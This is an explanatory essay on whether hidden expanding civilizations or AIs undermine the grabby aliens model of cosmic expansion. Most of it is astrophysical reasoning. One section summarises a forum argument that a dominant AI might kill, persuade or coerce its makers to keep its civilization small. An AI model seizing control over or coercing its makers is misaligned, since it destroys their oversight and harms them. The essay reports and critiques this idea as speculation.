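# Could quiet expanding civilizations or AIs undermine the grabby aliens model?

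## What does the grabby aliens model say, and where does visibility enter?

The grabby aliens model is a statistical model of how technological civilizations spread through the universe. The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson, developed it to explain why humans seem to have appeared very early in the universe's habitable history and why astronomers see no sign of anyone else. In the model, a small share of civilizations become "grabby", meaning that they expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they hold, and last until other grabby civilizations displace them. Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2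 billion years.

Critics have questioned the word "visibly". A civilization, or an AI that outlived or escaped its makers, might spread across many galaxies without making changes that distant observers would notice. The original model leaves out these "quiet expanders".

The physicist S. Jay Olson began publishing models of this kind several years before the name "grabby aliens" appeared. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2014) borrowed the mathematics that physicists use for bubbles in a phase transition such as boiling. Each civilization starts at a random point and grows as a sphere, until the spheres fill all of space. Olson's list of possible expanders already included an AI with a crude goal, switched on without safeguards, that keeps expanding beyond its home galaxy. Hanson and his co-authors kept the growing spheres and simplified the assumptions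 about when civilizations appear. They first posted their paper in February 2021 as "A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens", according to the list of versions in *Grabby Aliens*, by Hanson, Martin and colleagues. The *Astrophysical Journal* published the same paper under a new title that November.

### Hard steps and human earliness

The model starts from the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 proposal that evolution may have to pass several hard steps to produce a technological species. Hard steps are transitions so unlikely that each would on average take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Candidates include the origin of life and the origin of complex cells. The chance that one such step happens within a time t is roughly proportional to t. If n steps must happen one after another, the chance that all have happened by time t rises as t to the power n. Cancer researchers have used the same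 mathematics since the 1950s, because a cell typically needs six or seven improbable mutations before it turns cancerous.

When the power is high, a planet's chance of producing advanced life rises steeply with the time it stays habitable. Doubling that time doubles the chance if there is one hard step, but multiplies it by 2⁶ = 64 if there are six. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. A high power also makes success more likely late in the habitable period. With six steps, half of all successes come in the last 11% of it.

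This makes humans look early. The Sun will last about 10 billion years, and about 95% of stars will outlast it. In a plain-language summary, Hanson, Martin and colleagues put the average star's lifetime at over five trillion years, while the universe is now 13.8 billion years old. If planets around the small, long-lived stars are habitable, nearly all advanced life should arise there, trillions of years from now. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even when they assume that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans are among about the first 11% to appear if there are six hard steps.

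Both premises are disputed. Astronomers disagree about whether small stars are good hosts for life, and the astronomer David Kipping (2026) notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that other researchers have forcefully challenged the hard-steps account.

### The deadline and the three parameters

Hanson and his co-authors explain why humans appeared so early by proposing a deadline. If grabby civilizations will fill the universe within some billions of years, and no independent civilization can arise in a region once they hold it, then nobody in humanity's position will appear during the trillions of later years on long-lived planets. The deadline makes our date unremarkable by limiting the comparison group to civilizations that arise before the universe is full, not by causing us to arrive early. In one of the simulated scenarios, with a power of six and expansion at half the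 speed of light, a quarter of grabby civilizations originate before the universe is 15.3 billion years old and three quarters before it is 21.2 billion.

Some of that agreement is built in, since the model takes humanity's date as an input. The deadline brings the typical date down from trillions of years to billions. Hanson and colleagues prefer it to the rival explanation, that planets of small stars are uninhabitable, because a deadline applies whatever path advanced life takes. The rival explanation depends on a path much like Earth's. If advanced life can also arise on ocean worlds, for example, many of the usual objections to small stars weaken.

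The model has three free parameters, and its authors claim to know each to within about a factor of four.

The first is the power n, which Hanson and his co-authors estimate from Earth's history. According to the hard-steps mathematics, on a planet where every step succeeded in time, the steps should be about evenly spaced, however much they differ in difficulty. Each step, and the time left over after the last one, should on average take up the whole habitable window divided by n + 1. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years. Roughly 1.1 billion of those remain, which implies about four hard steps. Life took perhaps 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies twelve or thirteen. Hanson and his co-authors settle on a middle estimate of 6 and a plausible range of 3 to 12. The estimate is loose because the two clues differ by a factor of three, but even the low end is enough to make humans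 look early if planets can last long enough. The paper also argues that a power law is still at least a crude approximation for galaxy-sized volumes instead of single planets.

The second parameter is how often grabby civilizations arise, and its value is set using today's date. The argument is that humans have some chance of giving rise to a grabby civilization within about ten million years, which is very short on this timescale, so today's date is close to a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. This holds even if our descendants never expand. Hanson and colleagues compare it to someone on a strange planet who judges, from how things bounce, that they could jump 1.3 metres, and so learns about the planet's gravity without having to jump.

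These two numbers are enough to simulate the pattern. The simulation places possible origins at random through space and time, with more of them at later dates, and deletes every one that falls inside the region of an earlier civilization. On average, when a new grabby civilization begins, others hold between a third and a half of the universe. This share does not depend on how fast they expand. Halving the speed halves the distances between civilizations and leaves the pattern otherwise the same, so slower expansion means more and smaller regions.

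The third parameter is that speed, and the evidence for it is an absence: nobody has seen an alien region in the sky.

### How a half-occupied universe can look empty

Hanson concedes in his blog post *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens* that the occupied share seems to contradict what we observe, because if aliens have transformed something like 40% of the universe, we would expect to notice. The explanation is a selection effect.

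If a civilization starts expanding a billion light-years away at half the speed of light, its first light reaches us after one billion years and its frontier after two billion, ignoring the expansion of the universe. We can therefore see it before it arrives only if it started between one and two billion years ago. If it had started earlier, it would already be here, and humans would not have evolved on an untouched Earth. Faster expansion narrows this interval to about 110 million years at 90% of lightspeed and about 10 million at 99%.

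The same holds in every direction and at every distance. Our past light cone is the set of all places and times from which light, or anything slower, could have reached us by now. Inside it lies a narrower cone containing the places and times from which an expanding frontier would have reached us too, and our existence tells us that no grabby civilization began there. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, shows that if expanders travel at a fraction v of lightspeed, the part of the light cone where a visible one could have started is the fraction 1 − v³. From this Olson derives the chance of seeing at least one, given the share h of the universe that expanders now hold:

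chance = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1)

The last column below puts h = 45%, the middle of the range in the grabby aliens paper, into this formula.

| Expansion speed (fraction of lightspeed) | Interval in which a civilization a billion light-years away is visible but has not arrived | Share of our past light cone where a visible one could have started | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 billion years | 96% | over 99.9% |
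| 1/2 | 1 billion years | 88% | 98% |
| 3/4 | 330 million years | 58% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 110 million years | 27% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 10 million years | 3% | 2% |

So a universe nearly half full of fast expanders would usually look empty to anyone in humanity's position. In *Once we can see them, it’s too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in lay terms that a sphere growing at almost the speed of light becomes visible only when its surface has almost arrived. Olson (2015) reached a similar result before the grabby aliens paper. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* covers 81 scenarios, and in every one with expansion at 90% of lightspeed, the expected number of visible civilizations was below one, however far astronomers could look.

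Small size or great distance probably does not explain why present telescopes have not found the regions. The civilization in the example, a billion light-years away and expanding at half of lightspeed, would look about 37 degrees wide, some seventy times the width of the full Moon, if it had started 1.5 billion years ago. It would look smaller than the Moon only if it had started within the last eight million years or so of its billion-year interval, a chance of under 1%. Hanson concludes more generally in his post that we see such regions huge or not at all, and that there is little point in building bigger telescopes to find tiny ones.

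We can then use the empty sky to infer how fast grabby civilizations expand. Hanson and colleagues compare how many simulated civilizations see nothing at their origin with how many see at least one alien region. Slow expansion fits the empty sky somewhat better in their simulations than in the table, because the simulations include civilizations that arise early, when less of the universe is occupied and there is less to see. Even so, speeds below about a third of lightspeed fit very badly, especially when the power n is high, and they conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. This inference depends on the changes being conspicuous. If the regions looked only subtly different from untouched space, a possibility the paper raises, we could infer nothing about speed from an empty-looking sky.

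### What the word "grabby" bundles together

The philosophers Friederich and Wenmackers (2023), in *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, published in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, separate five properties that the model combines:

- Fast: the civilizations keep expanding at close to the highest practical speed.
- Undying: they last on cosmic timescales, and do not disappear before they meet others like themselves.
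- Loud: they make clearly visible changes to the regions they hold.
- Suppressive: they let no new civilization arise in those regions.
- Power-lawed: their births follow the hard-steps rule, rare at first and then rapidly more common.

The third property doesn't follow logically from the others. Kipping's model, for instance, keeps fast expansion and the suppression of new observers but assumes no visible signature. Loudness also comes in degrees. A shell of collectors built around a star to capture most of its light would count as loud, while machinery that altered matter only on microscopic scales would not. A footnote in Olson's 2018 paper, which predates the grabby aliens paper, allows that expanders might avoid detection, or might spread without using resources in any way we could see, but sets the case aside as beyond the paper's scope.

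The 2021 paper calls a civilization "quiet" if it fails to expand fast, last long or make visible changes. A quiet expander fits that wording, but the paper's estimate of how rare quiet civilizations are concerns those with little cosmic impact, so it doesn't cover quiet expanders.

The mildest form of the objection denies that expanders are loud but keeps the other four properties. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a 2026 paper on expansion by autonomous AI, challenges the model on this point and reinterprets its assumption about what observers would see. In this version, expanders are hidden but still prevent anyone else from arising, so the fact that humans evolved here still shows that Earth is outside their territory.

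Friederich and Wenmackers go further and suggest that expanders that are not loud may let new civilizations arise in the regions they hold. Such expanders might value what an independent civilization could teach them, or be unable to suppress newcomers without making changes that others would see. They might still stop the newcomers from becoming rivals.

The original model also uses visibility to decide which civilizations to count. Hanson and colleagues do not strictly require grabby civilizations to stop others from arising in their regions, but they leave any that do arise out of the count because those civilizations would plainly see where they were. Humans see no sign of being inside such a region, which is part of the case for treating our date as a sample from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions rule out the zoo hypothesis,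 the old proposal that aliens know about us and deliberately stay out of sight. If expanders are both quiet and tolerant, we cannot tell from our existence or the look of the sky whether we live inside a region that someone already holds.

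## What survives if expanders cannot be seen?

The grabby aliens model assumes that we would notice an occupied region from outside, as a changed patch of sky, and that we would know if we were living inside one. If only the first assumption fails, we can no longer use the model to estimate how fast civilizations expand, and without that speed we have no firm estimate of how many there are. If the second fails too, the model may no longer explain why humans appeared so early.

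Hanson and his co-authors considered dropping the outside assumption. In the post *Are Expansive Aliens Obvious?*, Hanson grants that the absence of visible aliens may seem the most questionable of the facts behind the model, and works out what follows if astronomers have missed the difference between occupied and empty space. The 2021 paper contains a similar passage. Both keep the inside assumption, so the model excludes the zoo hypothesis.

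How much evidence we lose by dropping the outside assumption depends on how fast civilizations expand. Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, runs the same calculations on two observations: that no grabby civilization lies in our past light cone, and that we are not inside a grabby region. The first rules out origins anywhere in the light cone, while the second rules out only those in the narrower cone from which a frontier would have reached us. At 99% of lightspeed the two cones are almost the same, but at a twentieth of lightspeed the narrower one has only 1/8,000 of the other's volume. Visibility therefore hardly matters for very fast expanders, but for slow ones almost everything we learn from the empty sky depends on the outside assumption.

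In a reply to a reader, Cook estimates the chance that at least one other civilization as advanced as ours arose within our past light cone. It is about 50% if we are sure that no grabby region is in view, and about 80% if we are sure only that we are not inside one. Both estimates use a rule of reasoning that favours hypotheses on which more observers share our situation.

The assumption that we are not inside an expander's territory is easy to defend if expanders prevent new civilizations from arising there. Cook points out that the assumption then adds no information beyond the fact that we exist.

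### Regions that look almost untouched

Suppose first that occupied regions look only slightly different from afar, and that we would still know if we were in one. The model's dates and the time civilizations wait before meeting one another then stand even if the expansion speed is different, because speed changes only the distances between civilizations. In the scenario with a power of six, Hanson and colleagues find that half of all new grabby civilizations first meet another between about 0.5 and 2.2 billion years after they begin.

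One small part of the dating does depend on what we see in the sky. Civilizations that see no expanders when they begin tend to be early, so an empty sky suggests that humans come somewhat early in the order of grabby births. If the expanders' regions are too subtle for us to spot, an empty sky no longer suggests this.

If expanders cannot be seen, we lose the model's estimate of their speed entirely. We are left with Hanson's argument from motive in *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens*, that civilizations trying to grab as much as they can will expand as fast as they can. That may be right, but no observation of the sky would support it.

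Losing the estimate of expansion speed matters because the number of civilizations depends on the cube of that speed. If frontiers move a tenth as fast, each civilization fills a thousandth of the volume, so filling the same share of the universe by the same date takes a thousand times as many civilizations.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations appear about once per million galaxies if they expand at over half the speed of light. If we take that as the rate at half lightspeed, expansion at a twentieth of lightspeed gives one per thousand galaxies. On the paper's count of galaxies, the typical spacing between origins shrinks from about 800 million light-years to 80 million. The slower speed would not change when our descendants meet another civilization. If that meeting were a billion years away, the other civilization's frontier would now be about 100 million light-years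 from us instead of a billion, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

The paper counts so many dwarf galaxies that its average galaxy has only about 100 million stars. The Milky Way, with about 100 billion, counts as a thousand of these. So if civilizations expand at a twentieth of lightspeed, the model implies roughly one grabby civilization for every galaxy like ours. The model also becomes less trustworthy around this point. Hanson and colleagues treat galaxies as evenly spread, and they expect the model to be less accurate at scales below about 30 megaparsecs (100 million light-years), where real galaxies cluster.

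According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the model's parameters would still constrain how densely hidden expanders are spread through space, but only for a given speed. The paper considers probes travelling at 1% to 10% of lightspeed, and the implied density varies by a factor of a thousand across that range.

### Circles in the sky

The subtle version predicts long circular arcs in the sky that separate occupied space from untouched space, and Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers could search for them. A civilization that expands equally fast in all directions fills a sphere, which has a circular outline. Light from the far side set out earlier, when the region was smaller, so we would see its shape distorted in depth, but the distortion is symmetrical about our line of sight and the outline stays circular. Where two regions have met, only part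 of each circle remains.

These arcs would be enormous. The 37-degree-wide region in the earlier example would have a border about 114 degrees long. Circles at different distances could overlap, since the regions are mostly empty space and probably transparent.

Slower expansion would put more circles in our sky. Olson's formula for the chance of seeing an expander implies that a few regions would cross our past light cone if they expanded at half the speed of light, and thousands would at a twentieth. Astronomers would still need to know what differs across a border, such as the colour or brightness of galaxies, and the model doesn't specify this. If expanders left no outward trace, there would be no arcs to find, but the model's dates would hold just as well.

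### Why quiet civilizations are supposed to be rare

The rarity claim in the 2021 paper's title is about the precursors of grabby civilizations, not quiet expanders. These precursors are civilizations like ours that have not expanded, and most of them perhaps never will. Hanson and colleagues suppose that one in every R precursors gives rise to a grabby civilization, and ask how large R must be before we should expect other precursors near us.

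For a power of six and expansion at the speed of light, R, the ratio of precursors to grabby civilizations, must exceed 10,000 before we should expect even one other precursor ever to have arisen in our galaxy. This is because grabby civilizations arise in only one of every 10,000 galaxies like ours under those assumptions, so their precursors must outnumber them 10,000 to one to average one per galaxy. If precursors last a million years on average, R must exceed ten million before we should expect another to be active in our galaxy now.

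Critics have mistaken these thresholds for estimates. Kipping took the figure of 10,000 as a prediction of humanity's chance of becoming grabby, and the astrophysicist Avi Loeb concluded that the chance must be below one in 10,000. In the post *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replies that the paper gives no estimate of that chance. He adds that if no other civilization ever arose in the Milky Way, 10,000 is an upper limit on R and humanity's prospects could be good. The claim that quiet aliens are rare therefore depends on how often civilizations like ours become grabby, and people who think this happens often should expect to find few others nearby.

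The thresholds also depend on the speed of expansion. Hanson and colleagues give them for lightspeed, with rules for scaling them to other speeds. The figures below are not in the paper but come from applying those rules to a tenth of lightspeed, which Hanson and colleagues consider too slow to fit the empty sky. The threshold for one precursor ever in our galaxy falls with the cube of the speed, from 10,000 to about 10. For one active now, the stated rule is the square of the speed, which lowers the threshold from ten million to about 100,000, but the paper's formula for the same quantity contains the cube, which gives 10,000. The cube looks right, since slowing expansion to a tenth of lightspeed multiplies the precursors in each galaxy by a thousand, whether we count all of them or only those alive today.

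At a threshold of 10, someone who gives humanity a one-in-ten chance of becoming grabby could expect one other civilization to have arisen in the Milky Way at some time. If grabby civilizations expand at lightspeed, the same person should expect none. The claim that precursors are rare therefore depends on expanders being visible. Precursors are rare because grabby civilizations are far apart, which follows from their expanding fast, and the evidence that they expand fast is that we can't see them. Hidden expanders might be fast anyway, and then the claim would hold, but our failure to see them would not be evidence for it.

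### Invisible expansion that still shuts others out

In the 2026 model, Kipping treats suppressive expansion with no visible signature as an infection. Each galaxy starts uninfected and becomes infected when something within it begins to spread or a spreading front arrives from elsewhere.

The model has three parameters: the rate at which infections start in each galaxy, the speed at which they spread, and the earliest time at which any can begin. From these Kipping calculates X, the average number of infections that would have reached a given galaxy by now, counting any that began there. If infections start independently, the chance that a galaxy has escaped them all is e^(−X), so the infected share of the universe is

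f = 1 − e^(−X)

Half the universe is infected when X is about 0.7, and 99.9% is infected when X is about 7. A tenfold rise in the rate at which infections start is therefore enough to take the universe from half infected to almost completely infected.

Kipping calculates how rare infections can be and still fill half the universe by today. If they spread at a tenth of lightspeed and can start once the universe is 4.5 billion years old, about the time Earth took to produce a technological species, one galaxy in a million must have launched one. A more cautious start at 7.3 billion years allows for when the oldest known rocky planets formed, and raises the requirement to one galaxy in 240,000. If infections spread at close to lightspeed from the earlier start, one galaxy in a billion is enough.

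These rates would fill half the universe, but Kipping does not claim that half of it is full. The required rate is lower than in the grabby aliens model largely because Kipping lets infections start at a constant rate, so some start early and grow for many billions of years. The hard-steps rule in the grabby aliens model instead puts most births in recent times. The two papers also count galaxies differently, so their figures per galaxy are not directly comparable.

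Kipping's result means that even hidden suppressive expanders would be incompatible with some histories of our region. If they were common and had started early, one would probably have reached us, visible or not. But the model does not explain why humans appeared so early. Kipping applies it only to the present, because a forecast would have to include the decline of star formation and the deaths of stars, which the model omits.

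### Expanders we might be living among

So far we have taken it as known that Earth lies outside any expander's region. If expanders are both hidden and tolerant of newcomers, Earth could lie deep within one.

First, if expanders cannot be seen, we can no longer treat today's date as a sample from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. Hanson and colleagues count only civilizations born outside anyone else's region. If we might have been born inside one, our date may follow a different distribution.

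The argument also needs humans to have some chance of starting a grabby civilization. Expanders that tolerate newcomers but block potential rivals would remove that chance. A reader commenting on *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* similarly argues that a quiet civilization that arose unusually early could reduce the chance of anyone becoming grabby, perhaps to zero, across a huge volume of space.

The deadline also disappears if planets inside occupied regions keep producing civilizations at the natural rate, because a full universe produces them on the same schedule as an empty one. The model then no longer explains why we appeared so early, which is the puzzle Hanson and his co-authors set out to solve. Anyone who believes in tolerant expanders needs another explanation, such as the idea that small stars make poor hosts for life.

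Expanders might not stay tolerant, however. They could later close their regions to newcomers, for instance when they meet competitors, and this would bring back a deadline. The sooner the deadline came, the better it would explain why humans appeared when they did. If the chance of advanced life in a region rises as the sixth power of time, and the region closes when the universe is 20 billion years old, about 11% of the civilizations that ever arise there will have appeared by now. If it closes at twice the universe's present age, the figure is under 2%, and humans look early again. A delay of a billion years or two therefore weakens the explanation only slightly, but a delay of ten billion largely defeats it.

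A reader's comment on *Are Expansive Aliens Obvious?* suggests a compromise where expanders take over lifeless planets but leave alone any that already have life, or advanced life. A planet would then be spared only if it reached that stage before the expanders arrived. For Earth, the relevant date would be perhaps 10 or 13 billion years after the Big Bang, rather than today. The reader infers that the universe would have been half full earlier than in the original model, and that the nearest grabby civilization would be closer.

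This version keeps the deadline only if the hard steps come before protection begins, as the reader assumes. If several hard steps remained when protection began, protected planets around long-lived stars would keep producing civilizations for trillions of years, and we would again need to explain why we appeared so early.

The table sets these cases side by side.

| What expanders are like | Deadline that explains human earliness | Today's date as a sample of grabby births | Speed, and so number per galaxy |
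|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous (original model) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Slightly different from afar, but we would know from inside | Kept | Kept | Lost, unless astronomers find circular borders |
| Invisible from afar and suppressive | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Spare planets that already have life | Kept if the hard steps come before protection | Replaced by the date Earth became protected | Lost |
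| Hidden and tolerant, but close their regions later | Kept only if they close them soon | Lost | Lost |
| Hidden and tolerant for good | Lost | Lost | Lost |

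## Why might civilizations or their AIs expand without showing it?

Quiet expanders undermine the grabby aliens model only if a civilization might have a reason to spread far while leaving its territory looking untouched. Hanson and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that such expansion would be unusual.

The grabby aliens argument for visible expansion starts from life on Earth. Species, cultures and organizations have tended to spread into new territory whenever they could. Where the territory offered resources that helped them reproduce, selection favoured expansion, whatever the individuals involved wanted. Using resources also tends to change how a place looks to anyone who can see it well enough. The distances between stars make it hard for a civilization to hold all its parts to one policy, so if some parts stop expanding, others will probably carry on.

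Hanson and his co-authors admit that these tendencies are "hardly iron laws of nature" and that perhaps only a tiny share of civilizations would expand this way. But those few could affect the universe far more than the rest.

Selection and weak coordination give us reason to expect that civilizations or their AIs will expand, but not that their expansion will be visible. Selection would favour a silent lineage as strongly as a visible one if both spread equally fast. The case for visibility therefore rests mainly on expanders' use of resources, and it is weaker if they need very few.

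### How little an expander might need

Probes may not need to capture much starlight. Some proposed designs run on fission, fusion or antimatter and take their fuel from planets, their atmospheres or the solar wind. Building collectors around every star also takes time, so a civilization or AI trying to expand quickly might leave most stars without them.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, independent researcher Sergey Ivliev puts figures on expansion that takes few resources. Ivliev starts from the threshold at which AI can run, repair and extend a civilization's industry away from its home planet with little help from living beings. To reach it, a civilization needs AI that can plan, robots that can build from local materials, off-planet factories for at least some key parts, computers that run for centuries, and probes with a decent chance of reaching nearby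 stars. Humanity might get there in roughly 50 to 200 years, an estimate Ivliev calls heuristic.

Past the threshold, expansion no longer needs living crews. A 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of lightspeed (0.01c) has a kinetic energy of

½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10⁶ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

One square kilometre at Earth's distance from the Sun receives this much energy from sunlight in about nine hours. Losses and braking would increase the energy needed, but the total would still be small for a civilization with industry in space.

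About 10,000 star systems lie within 100 light-years, so a civilization could send a probe to each by launching one a year for 10,000 years. Ivliev expects a careful AI to forbid probes from copying themselves without limit because that would be too dangerous. Even if each successful probe builds only two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

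Such an expansion would be hard to see even if nobody tried to hide it, because the probes are light, lie dormant for long periods, rarely send signals and avoid disturbing living worlds. Ivliev argues that if expansion usually looks like this, our failure to see a frontier is only weak evidence that nobody is expanding within our past light cone.

Ivliev's figures describe expansion within a galaxy, though, while grabby civilizations fill regions hundreds of millions of light-years across. At 1% of lightspeed, a frontier would take 250 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Over any given period, it would fill only 1/125,000 as much volume as a frontier moving at half the speed of light. Sparse probes might also be unable to defend their territory against an expander that uses whole stars.

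### Reasons to leave the stars alone

Travel that takes few resources makes quiet expansion possible, but an expander still needs a reason not to use what it finds when it arrives. Some might want to turn all the matter they can reach into something they value, such as vast numbers of digital minds, and their expansion would be hard to miss. Others might expand out of curiosity or to spot threats early, and neither aim requires rebuilding whole star systems.

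Civilizations might show restraint because they expect to meet others. An expander that wants to keep spreading after it meets its neighbours can try to drive them out or share space with them. Sharing can leave both sides better off, so civilizations that are open to it may end up the most widespread. Such civilizations would have reasons to leave their regions looking natural from the start. A region stripped of its resources has little to offer a partner. Visible engineering could also attract stronger rivals, give an enemy time to prepare, or mark the builder as a monopolist that others should attack.

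But an expander would have to give up resources long before this restraint benefited it. Hanson and his co-authors estimate that our descendants could meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. An expander facing a similar wait would leave most of its starlight unused all that time. Silence is also a poor way to show good intentions, because an expander planning a surprise attack would stay silent too.

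Defenders of quiet expansion suggest several other motives:

- **Internal stability:** a civilization that keeps only a thin presence in each place may be less likely to drift apart or fight itself.
- **Learning:** young civilizations might have something to teach, and an expander could best find out by letting them develop undisturbed.
- **Avoiding detection:** somebody hostile might be watching. An expander wouldn't need to be sure of this to stay hidden, which is roughly the idea behind the "dark forest" hypothesis.
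- **An enforced peace:** each civilization might leave most of space alone because a coalition would punish any that didn't, rather as states today generally leave international waters alone.

These motives would lead to different kinds of silence. An expander that fears enemies has to hide from observers in every direction, while one that wants to learn from young civilizations must also tolerate them. A civilization that spreads thinly to stay stable might not be hiding at all. All four motives are guesses about minds that may be very unlike ours, and only the enforced peace explains why a faction that disagreed would still comply.

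### What a dominant AI could enforce

AI might change what a civilization wants as well as what it can do. Ivliev's paper is partly a reply to Sergey Popov, who argued in a 2026 article that civilizations will hand their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would drop galactic expansion if prestige or romance were the main reasons for it. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks that a rational AI would still want backups away from home, provided that

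pV > c

Here V is the value the civilization places on its survival and knowledge, p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy or reset the civilization if it stayed in one place, and c is the value of the resources used for the probes, on the same scale as V. Because c is so small, almost any concern for survival is enough to justify sending them. The inequality explains why an AI would send probes, but not why it would send only a few small ones.

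*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that an AI might keep its civilization small. In its account, a civilization needs enormous computing power before it can build on a scale that others could see, and that much computing power will first produce artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans across intellectual work). An AI powerful enough to impose its will could then prevent large-scale expansion by killing, persuading or coercing its makers. The post treats coercion as the most likely route, because persuasion would have to work on everyone for good, and an AI that killed its makers would still have to choose to stay small itself.

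A reader objects that saying AIs come to dominate their makers explains little, because we see no large AI civilizations either. The reply in the comments is that if no AI dominates, the biological population and its AIs must both stay inconspicuous. Human history suggests that a biological population is unlikely to do so. A single dominant AI could have stable preferences and enforce them consistently, so if it wanted a small footprint, its whole civilization would have one.

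This helps explain how a civilization could stay quiet, but gives little reason to think its AI would want to. The post infers the AI's restraint from the empty sky, so that restraint can't serve as separate evidence of why the sky looks empty. The post is also mainly about AIs that prevent expansion. An AI that expanded quietly would have to send copies of itself across space and rely on each one to stay quiet, with messages taking thousands or even millions of years to arrive.

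### One defector is enough

Even if almost all civilizations stayed quiet, a single exception could be enough to produce signs we would see. The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that explanations based on how aliens typically behave fail unless the behaviour holds for every species in the galaxy throughout its history. Jason Wright and colleagues revived the argument in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) and called the assumption of such uniform behaviour the "monocultural fallacy". Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord make a similar point in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), writing that even if 99% of other civilizations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain why we see nobody.

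If each of 1,000 expanders independently has a 99% chance of staying quiet, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Small risks also add up within one civilization. If each of its billion sites independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever producing a loud breakaway, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Ivliev uses this kind of reasoning to argue that civilizations won't all refuse to expand, because their values differ and a small minority is enough. But it counts equally against the idea that they will all expand quietly. Ivliev accepts that hidden visitors could explain the empty sky, but only if every old civilization avoided using resources on a large scale. He prefers the explanation that no civilization past the threshold arose close enough to reach us.

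Defenders of quiet expansion reply that each site's chance of staying quiet may not be independent of the others'. If every site runs the same AI, or if the reasons for staying quiet would convince any faction that thought about them, the sites will tend to stay quiet or break away together. The majority could also hunt down the few that break away, as a large state can usually defeat a handful of rebels. Rebels deep inside settled space would have loyal neighbours on every side, but those at the frontier could head outwards and escape if they travelled as fast as their pursuers.

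Civilizations needn't all stay quiet, because quiet and loud expanders could each hold part of the universe. The sky might still look empty if the loud ones expanded so fast that we would rarely see them before they arrived. Quiet expanders might also be numerous enough to suppress every loud one that started, though loud expanders could equally prevail if they were more common.

The first civilization to expand within a billion light-years or so may also have happened to be quiet and imposed its policy on everyone who came later. This requires one quiet civilization instead of thousands, so it largely avoids the problem of agreement between civilizations. But that civilization would still have to prevent its own members from defecting across the whole volume.

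### Would louder rivals outrun them?

Critics also suspect that quiet expanders would be slower, so louder rivals would take most of the available space. A civilization that captures most of a star's light will be visible, and one that captures less may have less energy for expanding quickly. Quiet expanders also put effort into staying hidden.

The reply to the objection that loud expanders would outrun quiet ones is that large structures use up resources too, and it is hard to get their energy to scouts already travelling near top speed. Similarly, an army racing across empty country would send light scouts ahead before it built anything massive. The objection is much weaker if both quiet and loud expanders can reach the practical speed limit without using all their resources.

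Judging by the energy required, even fast expanders could probably go unnoticed. A 10 kg probe at 99% of lightspeed carries about 120,000 times as much energy as Ivliev's slow probe. Ignoring losses, a collector of a million square kilometres at Earth's distance from the Sun would gather enough energy for one launch about every 70 minutes. It would catch less than four trillionths of the Sun's light, far too little for a distant observer to notice. Braking at the destination is harder, and heavier probes would need more energy, but an expander could use thousands of times as much and still leave its star looking almost unchanged.

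Speed matters less once frontiers meet. A reader's comment on *Hidden universal expansion*, a LessWrong post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggests that a couple of thousand tonnes of observatories and industry might be enough to defend a star system. The first to arrive would have a head start in building forces against later probes, so an expander could hold most systems while leaving them nearly untouched. Such a defence might stop a lone probe, but a neighbour that had spent millions of years using whole stars would be much harder to stop.

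### Hiding only until arrival

Armstrong finds it hard to see why a civilization would hide permanently. The post follows a paper Armstrong co-wrote on the "aestivation hypothesis", in which civilizations expand quickly and then lie dormant until the universe is colder and they can compute more efficiently. Armstrong points out that even dormant civilizations should want machines to gather intergalactic gas and stop stars from drifting out of galaxies.

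An expander might have reason to hide for a while, because light from its territory reaches the next civilization before the expander arrives. With a hundred years' warning, that civilization might rush to build advanced AI, enclose its sun in collectors and launch escape ships at a large fraction of lightspeed. The expander might never catch those who escaped, and over billions of years they could develop ways to harm it. It might therefore put off visible engineering until it had surrounded anyone who could flee.

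Temporary hiding matters only to observers whom the expanders have not reached but light from their expansion could have. For us to be such observers, the expanders must have started in a particular part of our past light cone. Olson's formula for that part's share of the cone is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The share is 27% at 0.9c and 3% at 0.99c.

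Armstrong imagines expanders delaying their large projects by years or decades, but delays that short would surprise only near neighbours. If the expander travels at 0.9c, a civilization 1,000 light-years from its home gets about 110 years' warning, and a delay of several decades removes much of that. A civilization a billion light-years away gets about 110 million years' warning. To surprise it, the expander would have to leave the stars around its home visibly unused for nearly all that time.

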